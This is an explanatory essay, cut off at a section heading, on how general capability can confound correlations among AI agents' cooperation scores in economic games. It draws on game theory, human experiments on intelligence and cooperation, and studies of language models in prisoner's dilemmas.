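# General capability as a confound in correlations among AI agents' cooperative behaviors

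## How could capability be mistaken for a disposition to cooperate?

An AI agent is a system, today usually a large language model with tools, that makes decisions and carries them out on someone's behalf. Agents have begun to negotiate and trade with one another, and researchers want to know how cooperative they are. Researchers usually test this with economic games, in which each player's points depend on what everyone chooses. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models on 38 such games. In the ten games that measure cooperation, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

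A model's cooperation score depends partly on how well it understands the game, even though the score is easily read as something close to a character trait. An agent that cannot work out which action earns more will sometimes cooperate by accident, and an agent that works this out very well will cooperate whenever cooperation earns more. General capability (what an AI system's scores on many unrelated ability tests have in common, "capability" for short) can therefore raise or lower cooperation scores even when no agent has any regard for the other players.

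### The games

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Affonso used the following payoffs, shown as one player's points.

| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (R, the reward for mutual cooperation) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | 5 (T, the temptation to defect) | 1 (P, the punishment for mutual defection) |

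Defecting earns more than cooperating in each column. Against a partner who cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a partner who defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Game theorists therefore say that defection *dominates* cooperation, which is true for any payoffs with T > R > P > S. If both players defect, they get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

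Mutual defection is also the game's only *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. A player who switches to cooperation while its partner defects drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could defect and get 5 points.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In one of Affonso's versions, four players each decide how many of their ten tokens to put into a common pot, and every token in the pot pays half a token to each of the four. A contributor gets back only half of each token, so contributing nothing is the dominant choice, but the group gets two tokens for each one contributed. If everybody contributes everything, each player finishes with 20 tokens, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. A lone free rider among three full contributors finishes with 25.

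All of this holds for a one-shot game, where no one can reward or punish a player in a later round, but repetition changes the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran one of the first experiments in 1950, persuading two colleagues to play the game a hundred times in succession. The pair did not defect in every round. John Nash commented that this was no evidence against defecting in a single game, and he distinguished two kinds of repetition.

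If the players know the number of rounds, the last round is in effect a one-shot game, and a self-interested player defects in it. The round before then has no future cooperation to protect, so the player defects there too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. If the end is uncertain, there is no known last round to reason back from. Suppose each round is followed by another with a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability, and each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A player who defects gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). When another round is likely enough, a self-interested player therefore does better by cooperating. Cooperation chosen because it raises the agent's own total is *strategic cooperation*.

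### Correlated scores and the general factor

Suppose a researcher has cooperation scores for 25 models in two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. If the models that cooperate more in the first game also tend to contribute more in the second, the correlation between the two sets of scores, which can range from −1 to +1, is positive. A correlation near +1 means that a model's score in one game can be predicted almost exactly from its score in the other, and a correlation near zero means that one score is little help in predicting the other.

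When scores in many games all correlate positively, researchers can summarize them with a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for the correlations. Psychologists proposed general intelligence to account for such correlations among mental tests, and some researchers on human cooperation speak of a "cooperative phenotype" for a similar reason. A general factor would make AI agents easier to evaluate, since a few games that are easy to run would then predict behavior in untested situations.

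Affonso likewise asked whether a language model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma also trusts a stranger with money and makes fair offers. He ran a principal component analysis, a method for finding the dimensions along which many scores vary together, on measures such as each model's first-round choice and its change of behavior at the end of a game. The first dimension accounted for 24.8% of the variation, well above the average of about 4% expected with 25 models, and the second accounted for 10.1%. The method does not identify what a dimension represents, so the researcher has to interpret it. Affonso describes the first dimension in one place as overall "behavioural intensity", and in another describes the two dimensions together as consistent with prosociality and strategic competence. Strategic competence is the part of capability that games call on, such as reading payoffs,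 planning ahead and predicting the other player.

Two scores can correlate because a third variable, called a *confound*, influences both, without either affecting the other. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they are usually older and have had more schooling, so age is the confound. Among AI agents, capability could be the confound, and it would then be a mistake to call the source of correlated cooperation scores a disposition to cooperate.

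### Three agents

Three imagined agents make the problem concrete. All of them play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above.

The caring agent understands the game and gives its partner's points a weight *w* relative to its own, where *w* = 1 means that both count equally. If the partner cooperates, cooperation is worth 3 + 3*w* to the agent and defection is worth 5, so the agent cooperates if *w* is above two thirds. If the partner defects, cooperation is worth 5*w* and defection is worth 1 + *w*, so the agent cooperates if *w* is above one quarter. An agent with a weight above two thirds therefore cooperates whatever it expects the partner to do.

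The selfish agent understands the game equally well and has a *w* of zero. The random agent has no grasp of the payoffs and in effect tosses a coin. Their cooperation rates in three settings would be:

| Agent | One-shot game | Game likely to continue, partner punishes defection | Last round of a game of known length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Selfish | 0% | 100% | 0% |
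| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a researcher tested only games that were likely to continue, the caring and selfish agents would both get perfect cooperation scores. If the researcher averaged over equal numbers of one-shot and continuing games, the selfish and random agents would both score 50%. In one-shot games alone, the random agent would look much more cooperative than the selfish one because it understood the games less well.

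Suppose a population contains only selfish agents and random agents, and they play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a one-shot public goods game. The selfish agents score zero in both games, and the random agents score about 50% in both. The scores form two clusters on a scatter plot, and the correlation between the games is almost perfect. A general factor of "cooperativeness" would fit these data very well, but it would measure incompetence. If the agents play two continuing games instead, the selfish agents score 100% in both, while the random agents stay at 50%. The correlation is just as strong, but the capable, selfish agents now score higher.

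No real language model is as simple as these three, but a similar pattern appears in Affonso's data. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Mistral's Ministral 14B cooperated at nearly the same overall rate, 39.8% and 37.5%. However, Haiku cooperated in 68.5% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 5.1% after its opponent had defected. Ministral's rates were 48.3% and 24.1%, so its choices depended far less on its opponent's last move.

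The spread of the scores supports the same conclusion. Haiku's cooperation rate varied between games with a standard deviation of 39 points, because it cooperated nearly all the time with some opponents and hardly ever with others. Ministral's standard deviation was 18.6 points. An agent that made ten choices per game and cooperated at random 37.5% of the time would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. This comparison is rough, because not every game was a simple choice between two actions and Ministral did respond somewhat to its opponents, but Ministral still looks much closer to random than Haiku does.

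In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argued that if agents are not competent at pursuing goals, their cooperation or defection may not reflect any strategic intention. She warned that cooperation that comes from incompetence could give false reassurance about safety. Making the games more complex does not obviously help, because it makes cooperativeness harder to distinguish from general reasoning ability.

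### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The Cooperative AI Foundation builds its funding priorities around the distinction between cooperative capabilities, which are what a system can do, and cooperative propensities, which are what it tends to do. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* also calls propensities dispositions. Predicting a partner's next move is a capability, while spite, vengefulness and attachment to a particular idea of fairness are propensities. Of the three agents, the caring and selfish ones have the same capabilities but opposite propensities, and the random one lacks the capability that would let a propensity show in its choices.

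Neither capability nor a disposition to cooperate is good or bad in itself. In its companion page on *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that many capabilities are dual-use, since the skill that lets an agent find a fair compromise can also help it exploit the other side. The foundation is also wary of pure altruism, because anyone can exploit an agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, so few people would deploy one.

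"Cooperativeness" can mean several things. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 propensities and separates cooperativeness, a tendency to prefer joint outcomes, from altruism, which is valuing other players' gains. A narrow definition works best for studying confounding, so here a *disposition to cooperate* is how strongly an agent tends to accept a loss to benefit others when it understands the choice and gains nothing by it. These two conditions exclude the random agent's accidental cooperation and the selfish agent's strategic cooperation. The definition is closer to altruism than to what the foundation wants from a deployed agent, so a high score is not automatically a reason to recommend an agent.

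A model can be capable of cooperative behavior without being disposed to it. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) asked language models for help with ten invented local disputes, such as where to put a shelter, and had another model grade the answers. When the request was for a fair compromise, two Claude models scored 5 out of 5 for preserving dissenting views. When the user wanted the sharpest possible framing with only brief caveats, both scored below 3. The models evidently had the skill, but a mild change in the request was enough to stop them from using it. The drop was large, although ten scenarios make this a small pilot.

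The difference between capability and a disposition to cooperate matters for predicting how a model will behave when incentives change. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four social dilemmas, games in which individual gain and collective welfare conflict. The models played one-shot games first, then games under various arrangements that reward cooperation. On a scale where 0 is the result when everybody defects and 1 is the fully cooperative result, Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports an average of 0.072 for one-shot play and 0.587 when the same models met repeatedly. Since the models themselves had not changed, most of their cooperation depended on the incentive. They had been instructed to pursue selfish goals, so the experiment shows how well they follow an incentive more than what they would prefer without such instructions.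 GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was the only one that sometimes cooperated without any incentive, but we can't tell from its score whether it had some regard for its partner or just reasoned less well about payoffs.

In the ten-round games in Affonso's study, the models knew the length in advance. In round nine, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of its games and Claude Opus 4.6 in 55.6%, so an observer who stopped watching then would have expected the two to behave similarly. In round ten, when a partner could no longer retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of its games and Gemini 3 Pro in none of its 61.

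Gemini's record fits strategic cooperation, which takes some capability because a player has to notice that the last round is different. Claude's record is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that the model may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that it may simply not apply backward induction to these choices. The caring agent in the table cooperates even with defectors, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time after an opponent defected. It could have a preference for treating others as they treat it, or it could be copying its partner's last move without taking into account that the game is about to end. In the second case, part of what looks like a disposition is a gap in strategic reasoning.

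## Does intelligence explain why some people cooperate across games?

The idea of a general disposition to cooperate comes from research on people. In *Humans Display a 'Cooperative Phenotype' That Is Domain General and Temporally Stable*, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one part of the study, 576 people each made four one-shot decisions: how much to contribute to a public goods game, how to split money with a passive stranger (the dictator game), and how to play each of the two roles in a trust game. In the trust game, the first player can send money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return.

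People who were generous in one of these decisions tended to be generous in the others. A factor analysis, a method similar to Affonso's principal component analysis, placed all four decisions on one dimension and decisions to punish other players on another. Peysakhovich and colleagues called the first dimension the cooperative phenotype, although they acknowledged that other motives, such as expectations about the partner, also affect behavior in particular games. People who cooperated more on average across the games tended to endorse cooperative values more strongly, but they did not tend to report having helped others more often.

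Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for the same pattern among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, but most of the Norwegians played only the dictator game, so no correlation between games rests on more than 1,101 people. Giving in the dictator game correlated with public goods contributions at 0.31 in the United States, 0.22 in Norway, 0.13 in Austria and 0.12 in Sweden. The Norwegians' choices in a prisoner's dilemma were more weakly related to their choices in the other two games. The correlation was 0.13 with public goods contributions and 0.05 with dictator giving, and the second is indistinguishable from zero. The prisoner's dilemma came about four months later and consisted of a single yes-or-no choice, both of which would weaken a correlation.

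Behavior was fairly stable over those four months. Norwegians who had given nothing in both of the first games cooperated at a rate of about 30% in the second round of the survey, compared with about 50% for those who had given something and 60% for those who had given everything. The American figures from 2014 were similar, at 21%, 50% and 60%.

A correlation of 0.22 between two games can come from a fairly strong common cause. If one underlying variable affects both games and nothing else connects them, the correlation between the games is the product of their loadings, which are each score's correlation with that variable. Two loadings of 0.47 give a correlation of 0.22, and the variable then accounts for 22% of the variation in each game. This holds whether the variable is kindness or intelligence. For intelligence alone to produce the Norwegian result, it would have to correlate at about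 0.47 with generosity in both games, and in the same direction.

### What the shared variance consists of

In *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) asked whether behavior in different games correlates only because the games resemble one another. The games all involve anonymous strangers and money the player did not earn, so the shared variance might reflect how people react to laboratory games. The team had 276 people in Miami, most of them students, make six decisions in the dictator game and six in each role of the trust game.

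A model with only one factor fitted these 18 decisions badly. A model with three factors, one for each kind of decision, fitted well, and the three factors correlated at between 0.53 and 0.63. The researchers then rearranged the three-factor model into a *bifactor model*, which splits each decision into three parts:

decision = (*a* × general factor) + (*b* × factor specific to that game) + error

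One kind of decision has to serve as the reference and gets no specific factor of its own. The team chose the amount that people returned in the trust game, reasoning that considerations such as reciprocity and fairness all favor returning money. The general factor is therefore whatever makes people return money reliably, to the extent that it also shows in their other decisions. The team could not have based this choice on the data, since the model fits equally well with any of the three kinds of decision as the reference.

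A bifactor model can separate shared variance from game-specific variance without identifying what is shared, so the team looked for evidence outside the games, using questionnaires about altruism, trust and trustworthiness. The participants rated themselves, and 587 friends, relatives and partners also rated them. Two hundred participants played the games again at least a week later. The table shows the general factor's correlation with each questionnaire, with an asterisk where it is statistically distinguishable from zero.

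| Questionnaire | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, self-report | 0.20* | 0.10 |
| Altruism, peers' report | 0.17* | 0.15 |
| Trust, self-report | 0.21* | 0.00 |
| Trust, peers' report | 0.19* | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness, self-report | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Trustworthiness, peers' report | 0.33* | 0.24* |

The first-session results are good evidence for a broad trait. The participants' friends were not in the laboratory, and it is hard to see why a person who misread the rules of a trust game would have friends who rate them as trustworthy. McAuliffe and colleagues concluded that the shared variance is not explained entirely by features the games share.

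In the second session, the general factor lost most of its connection to the questionnaires, although people still behaved fairly consistently across the two sessions (correlations of 0.60 to 0.71). The smaller sample explains some of this loss, but probably not all. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that people arrive with cooperative habits that serve them well in daily life, where selfishness can lose them friends and damage their reputation, and then learn that it has no such consequences in the laboratory. The averages fit this account. Dictators gave 36% of their money in the first session and 29% in the second, and the share returned in the trust game fell from 42% to 36%. The share sent by first players, who can profit if their partner returns enough, hardly changed (50% and 49%).

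If this is right, the same game measures different things in people who understand its incentives and people who don't. The study didn't test participants' ability, so it can't show whether the more intelligent ones understood the incentives sooner.

### Intelligence in repeated games

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) provides direct evidence for repeated games. Students at the University of Warwick took an intelligence test made up of visual pattern puzzles, then returned two days later to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the main experiment, the researchers put higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without telling the students. Each student played many repeated games in a row, with a new partner for each.

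Players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. With a continuation probability of 0.75, both groups started out cooperating at similar rates. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group and stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring group.

This was not because the higher-scoring students were nicer. When the researchers asked afterwards whether people had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups gave similar answers. In sessions sorted by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, the more agreeable group cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the gap had mostly closed by the end. A cooperation score would therefore have reflected agreeableness if it covered only the opening rounds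 and intelligence if it covered only the later ones.

Proto and colleagues traced much of the later gap to one kind of mistake, defecting right after both players have cooperated. This gains 2 points but loses 23 in every later round if the partner responds by defecting for good. Students with lower scores did this more often. They did not make significantly more mistakes in the stag hunt, where abandoning mutual cooperation loses points immediately. Proto and colleagues compare the mistake to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. Some of these defections may have been deliberate, since a person who cares little about later rounds would also defect, but intelligence mattered only where defecting brought a short-term gain.

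The lower-scoring students also chose less profitable strategies overall. In the last five games, an estimated 44% of them followed a strategy of always defecting, compared with under 5% of the higher-scoring students. Conditional cooperation would have earned more than always defecting in both groups.

When the researchers lowered the continuation probability to 0.5, both groups cooperated little. Proto and colleagues take this as evidence that intelligent people are not unconditional cooperators. This is a reasonable conclusion, but it depends on setting aside one higher-scoring session in which cooperation rose. Cooperation could also still have been worthwhile in this version. With these payoffs, a self-interested player does well to keep cooperating with a partner who punishes defection as long as the continuation probability is above 0.08. But players don't know whether their partner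 will behave that way. Suppose every partner either always defects or cooperates until the other defects. Starting with cooperation is then worthwhile if at least 16% of partners are conditional cooperators when the continuation probability is 0.75, and at least 38% when it is 0.5. Cooperating in the shorter game therefore takes more trust in strangers, which intelligence alone does not provide.

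Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, repeated the experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg and added sessions that mixed lower- and higher-scoring people. Test scores again did not predict people's first choice. Over the first 20 games, people in the lower-scoring sessions cooperated about 22% less often than people in the mixed sessions, and people in the higher-scoring sessions cooperated about 10% more often. Compared with separate sessions, lower-scoring people learned to cooperate faster in mixed sessions, while higher-scoring people were less likely to cooperate after a partner had defected on them. An individual's cooperation score in a repeated game therefore depends partly on the other players.

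Older comparisons of groups also link ability to cooperation. Jones (2008), in *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?*, pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from many American universities and found that students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points on their school's average SAT score. Universities differ in much besides ability, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that sorts students from one university. But Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, in *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, also found that a pair's average test score predicted how much the pair cooperated over ten rounds. According to *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, which reviews this work, a person's own score did not predict how much that person cooperated. More capable players who followed strict backward induction would defect in all ten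 rounds, so ability evidently helped these pairs build cooperation more than it led them to defect by that reasoning.

Cooperation also depends on what players know about each other's ability. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players how intelligent their partner was reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players put less trust in less able partners.

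### Intelligence in one-shot games

The studies of the cooperative phenotype used one-shot games, in which more intelligent people should cooperate less if they understand the incentives better. Kanazawa and Fontaine found this pattern in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. They argue that human brains evolved to deal face-to-face with people they would meet again, and that understanding an anonymous, single encounter takes general intelligence. Their result doesn't depend on this evolutionary explanation, since people who find the rules hard to follow might treat the game as an ordinary social situation. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* also describes work by Yamagishi and colleagues, who found that people whose choices maximized their own earnings had higher IQs. They added that such people may be selfish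 only when they expect no future consequences.

Other results go the opposite way. Burks and colleagues (2009), cited by Proto and colleagues, found that people with higher IQ scores sent more money to their partner in a one-shot trust game. As second players, they returned more than others did after a large transfer and less after a small one. Kanazawa and Fontaine themselves describe a public goods experiment by Millet and Dewitte (2007) in which the people who gave more than their share were more intelligent than the rest. That experiment was unusual because participants first watched their group narrowly miss its target twice, so contributing extra may have been a sensible way to reach it.

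Intelligence could produce the correlations in the Norwegian data by itself only if it correlated with generosity at around 0.47 in each game. This is unlikely, because findings differ even on the direction of the link. Intelligence may still contribute something, and it could easily distort a comparison between one-shot and repeated games, since it seems to raise cooperation in repeated games and sometimes lower it in one-shot games.

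### Confusion

An intelligence test measures only indirectly whether someone understood a particular game, and many intelligent people skim instructions. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to measure misunderstanding directly. In one version of his public goods game, he paid people according to how their earnings ranked within the group. Contributions could no longer benefit the group as a whole, so people had little reason to contribute out of kindness, and he attributed the remaining contributions to confusion. He estimated that about 75% of people in the standard game were cooperative, and that about half of these were confused about the incentives, while the rest understood them and cooperated out of some form of kindness.

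In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) replaced the other players with computers and told participants so, which meant that contributions benefited no other person. They compared these contributions with those in an ordinary game and attributed about 54% of ordinary contributions to confusion. This is close to Andreoni's figure, which came from a different method.

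Both experiments estimate how much confusion adds to average cooperation. For correlations, it matters more whether confusion makes the same individuals look cooperative. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments*, found evidence that it does. Many economists sort people into free riders, who contribute nothing, and conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. Participants fell into the same types when they knew they were playing with computers, and their behavior with computers correlated with their behavior with people. Those who misunderstood how to maximize their earnings cooperated more. Answering the usual comprehension questions correctly did not guarantee that participants understood the game.

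People who contribute alongside a computer may not always be confused. McAuliffe and colleagues favor an explanation based on habit, in which a person may know that the partner is a machine and still do what usually works with people. Such a habit would be part of the person's social character and a reason to expect similar behavior elsewhere. One way to test this explanation is to hurry people's decisions. Confusion also can't explain everything, since by Andreoni's own estimate half of the cooperators understood the game clearly. McAuliffe and colleagues took unusual care to help participants understand, playing the instructions aloud, showing an example round, and making participants confirm the monetary consequences of each choice. Decisions in their first session still correlated across games and with what friends reported.

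It is easier to tell confused players from kind ones if we know in advance what each would do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots. The players knew that the robots would cooperate until the first defection and then defect for good. The researchers varied the probability that a game would continue to another round, so that cooperating was optimal in some games but not in others. Since no human partner could benefit, they could sort players into those who played optimally, those with a bias towards or against cooperating, and those who made strategic mistakes.

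The human evidence therefore supports a modest disposition to cooperate across one-shot games, although a good deal of the cooperation seen in them may come from people misunderstanding the game. Intelligence has a large effect on cooperation in repeated games, where foresight helps.

### From people to language models

The contrast between one-shot and repeated games should carry over to AI agents, because it follows from the payoffs and not from anything peculiar to human brains. Payoffs also depend on an agent's partners, so the scores of two models that played against different opponents may not be comparable.

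Ability varies more among language models than among the people in these studies, which makes it a stronger confound. The two groups in Heidelberg had IQs of 76 to 106 and 102 to 127, and all of them could follow written instructions and play a game with two buttons. Affonso's 25 language models included some that barely responded to what their opponent did and others that recognized the last round and changed their behavior for it. If ability correlates at 0.2 with cooperation in each of two games among students, it adds only 0.04 to the correlation between the games. If ability varied three times as much among models, and everything else stayed the same, its correlation with cooperation in each game would rise to about 0.52. Ability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.27 between the two games, more than the whole correlation that Reigstad and colleagues found in Norway.

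Small samples make such a correlation hard to interpret. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.22 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.6, even if the models are independent. They often aren't, because models from the same developer share training data and methods.

Language models also learn differently from people. Students in Warwick and Heidelberg started out alike and diverged as they gained experience. A language model usually starts each test with no memory of earlier ones, but its training data probably included a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so in some ways it resembles the returning participants in Miami more than the newcomers. Those returning participants' cooperation in the games had mostly stopped predicting what their friends said about them.

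## Do AI agents cooperate only when cooperation pays?

To find out how much of an agent's cooperation is strategic, a researcher can compare its behavior in games where a purely selfish agent would have a reason to cooperate with its behavior in games where a selfish agent would not. A game's payoffs and continuation probability determine which kind it is.

### When a selfish agent should cooperate

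Suppose an agent's partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, a strategy that game theorists call *grim trigger*. An agent that always cooperates earns R in every round. Each round is followed by another with probability δ, so its expected total is R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects from the start earns T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as profitable when

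R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Two players who both use grim trigger are in equilibrium at or above this threshold.

An agent that isn't sure about its partner needs a better reason. Suppose the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect in every round. Grim trigger then costs the agent P − S in the first round if the partner turns out to be a defector, and this loss has to be no larger than the gain from cooperating with a grim-trigger partner. Working this through gives a stricter condition, called *risk dominance*:

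δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S).

For the same payoffs, this is 0.6. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) note in *Playing Against the Machine* that people cooperate more in games that pass this test.

The table shows three worked examples. The last column gives the share of partners that must play grim trigger for it to be worthwhile, if all the others always defect.

| δ | Average length | Total from cooperating with a grim-trigger partner | Total from defecting on that partner | Grim-trigger partners needed |
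|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 rounds | 5.0 | 5.7 | No share is enough |
| 0.55 | 2.2 rounds | 6.7 | 6.2 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 5 rounds | 15.0 | 9.0 | 14% |

At δ = 0.4, even permanent punishment cannot deter a selfish agent from defecting. At δ = 0.55, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but an agent should attempt it only if it is fairly confident that its partner will reciprocate. At δ = 0.8, a small chance of meeting a conditional cooperator makes cooperation worth trying.

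If players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in any round, however long the game is, by the backward induction described earlier. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves this for a donation game, in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit another player.

The argument for defecting in the last round assumes only that the agent wants more points. For earlier rounds, the agent must also expect its partner to defect later whatever the agent does now. Suppose the partner might copy the agent's previous move, even in the last round. With two rounds left, cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8 points from such a partner, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating and then defecting earns 1 point, while defecting twice earns 2. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore earns more on average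 if the partner has more than a one-in-three chance of being a copier. A selfish and competent agent could reasonably cooperate for the first nine of ten rounds, so only the last round gives a clear test.

### What the comparison can show

Of the three imagined agents from earlier, only the selfish one would respond to a change in δ, going from never cooperating to cooperating with any partner it expected to reciprocate. The rate of cooperation in games where it isn't an equilibrium therefore reflects disposition or error, and the rise in games where it is an equilibrium reflects strategic competence. A single average over both sets of games mixes the two.

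When cooperation does not rise, the result is harder to interpret, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium in every repeated prisoner's dilemma. If an agent expects its partner to defect, defecting is the right response at any δ. Anwar and Georgalos show how much such expectations can matter. In three of their four treatments, people played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and knew that their partner was an AI. The continuation probability was 0.8, above both the equilibrium threshold (0.35 with their payoffs) and the risk-dominance threshold (0.65). People cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication and in 84% when they could chat with the model before each game. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so people's ability to read them cannot have caused the difference. Chat let people agree on a plan, and some may also have felt bound by their promises.

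GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in 98% to 100% of the games without chat, and its later play was closest to tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Either a competent, selfish player or a well-disposed one might play this way at δ = 0.8. The experiment had no condition with a low δ, so its results can't distinguish between the two motives.

The thresholds are also exact only for an agent with no concern for its partner. At δ = 0.4, an agent that gives its partner's points about 15% of the weight of its own does better by cooperating with a grim-trigger partner. Some cooperation just below the threshold is therefore weak evidence of a strong disposition. One-shot games and known last rounds are a better baseline because a little concern doesn't change the best choice in them.

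### Random endings and fixed lengths

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated Pedro Dal Bó's experiment on people with six language models. Some games had a random ending, with a continuation probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Others had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds, to match the average length of the random games. Mutual cooperation earned each player 65 points and mutual defection 35, while a lone defector earned 100 and the other player 10. With these payoffs, the continuation probability must reach 0.54 for cooperation to be an equilibrium and 0.67 for it to be risk-dominant, so selfish players have a reason to cooperate only in the games with a probability of 0.75.

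The prompts asked each model to act as a student in a paid experiment and described the random ending as the roll of a die. Four copies of each model took part in every session and played against copies of all the models. The table shows how often people and models cooperated, in percent.

| Game | People | All six models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
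|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10.3 | 16.2 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 21.9 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 rounds | 10.1 | 21.4 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 rounds | 21.4 | 24.0 | 30.5 | 40.6 | 46.9 | 21.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| δ = 0 | 9.2 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 62.5 | 31.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| δ = 0.5 | 27.4 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| δ = 0.75 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 98.7 | 65.9 | 36.6 | 13.5 | 4.3 | 0.8 |

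At δ = 0.75, people and models cooperated equally often on average, so that game alone would not have shown how they differ. But people cooperated 28 percentage points more at 0.75 than at 0, while the models' average was less than 5 points higher.

The one-round game and the game with δ = 0 are strategically the same. People treated them the same way, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5% of the one-round games and in every game with δ = 0. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning possible future rounds was enough to prompt cooperation, even though the probability of a future round was zero. Each model made only 32 decisions in each game, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's increase from 12 cooperative choices to 32 is too large to attribute to chance. The two Claude models account for almost all of the difference between the games. The other four models cooperated about 9% of the time in both,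 much like people.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models in the group built mainly for reasoning, hardly cooperated in any of the games. In the one-round games, this is the selfish optimum. At δ = 0.75, defecting could also have scored higher against this set of partners, so it doesn't necessarily show a failure to see the value of cooperation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 98.7% of the time although many of its partners defected, so it can't have punished them much, and a player who always defected would have earned 100 points a round from it instead of 65. The two reasoning models had no way of knowing this in advance. Their scores are consistent with selfishness combined with pessimism about the partner, or with a habit of treating every round as a one-shot game.

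People's behavior didn't follow the thresholds exactly either. They cooperated in 27% of rounds at δ = 0.5, where a selfish player should defect, compared with 10% in the two-round game. A little kindness would be enough to explain this, because with these payoffs a person who values the partner's points only 6% as much as their own has a reason to cooperate with a grim-trigger partner.

Other studies have found that language models respond weakly to the continuation probability. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 largely ignored it, and Tewolde and colleagues report that repeated play in CoopEval was insensitive to it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) changed the incentive instead by having players either keep the same partner or switch partners. Cooperation is easier to sustain with a fixed partner, who can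 reward it and punish defection. People cooperated more with fixed partners, but the language models on average cooperated somewhat less with them.

### Five models and a known last round

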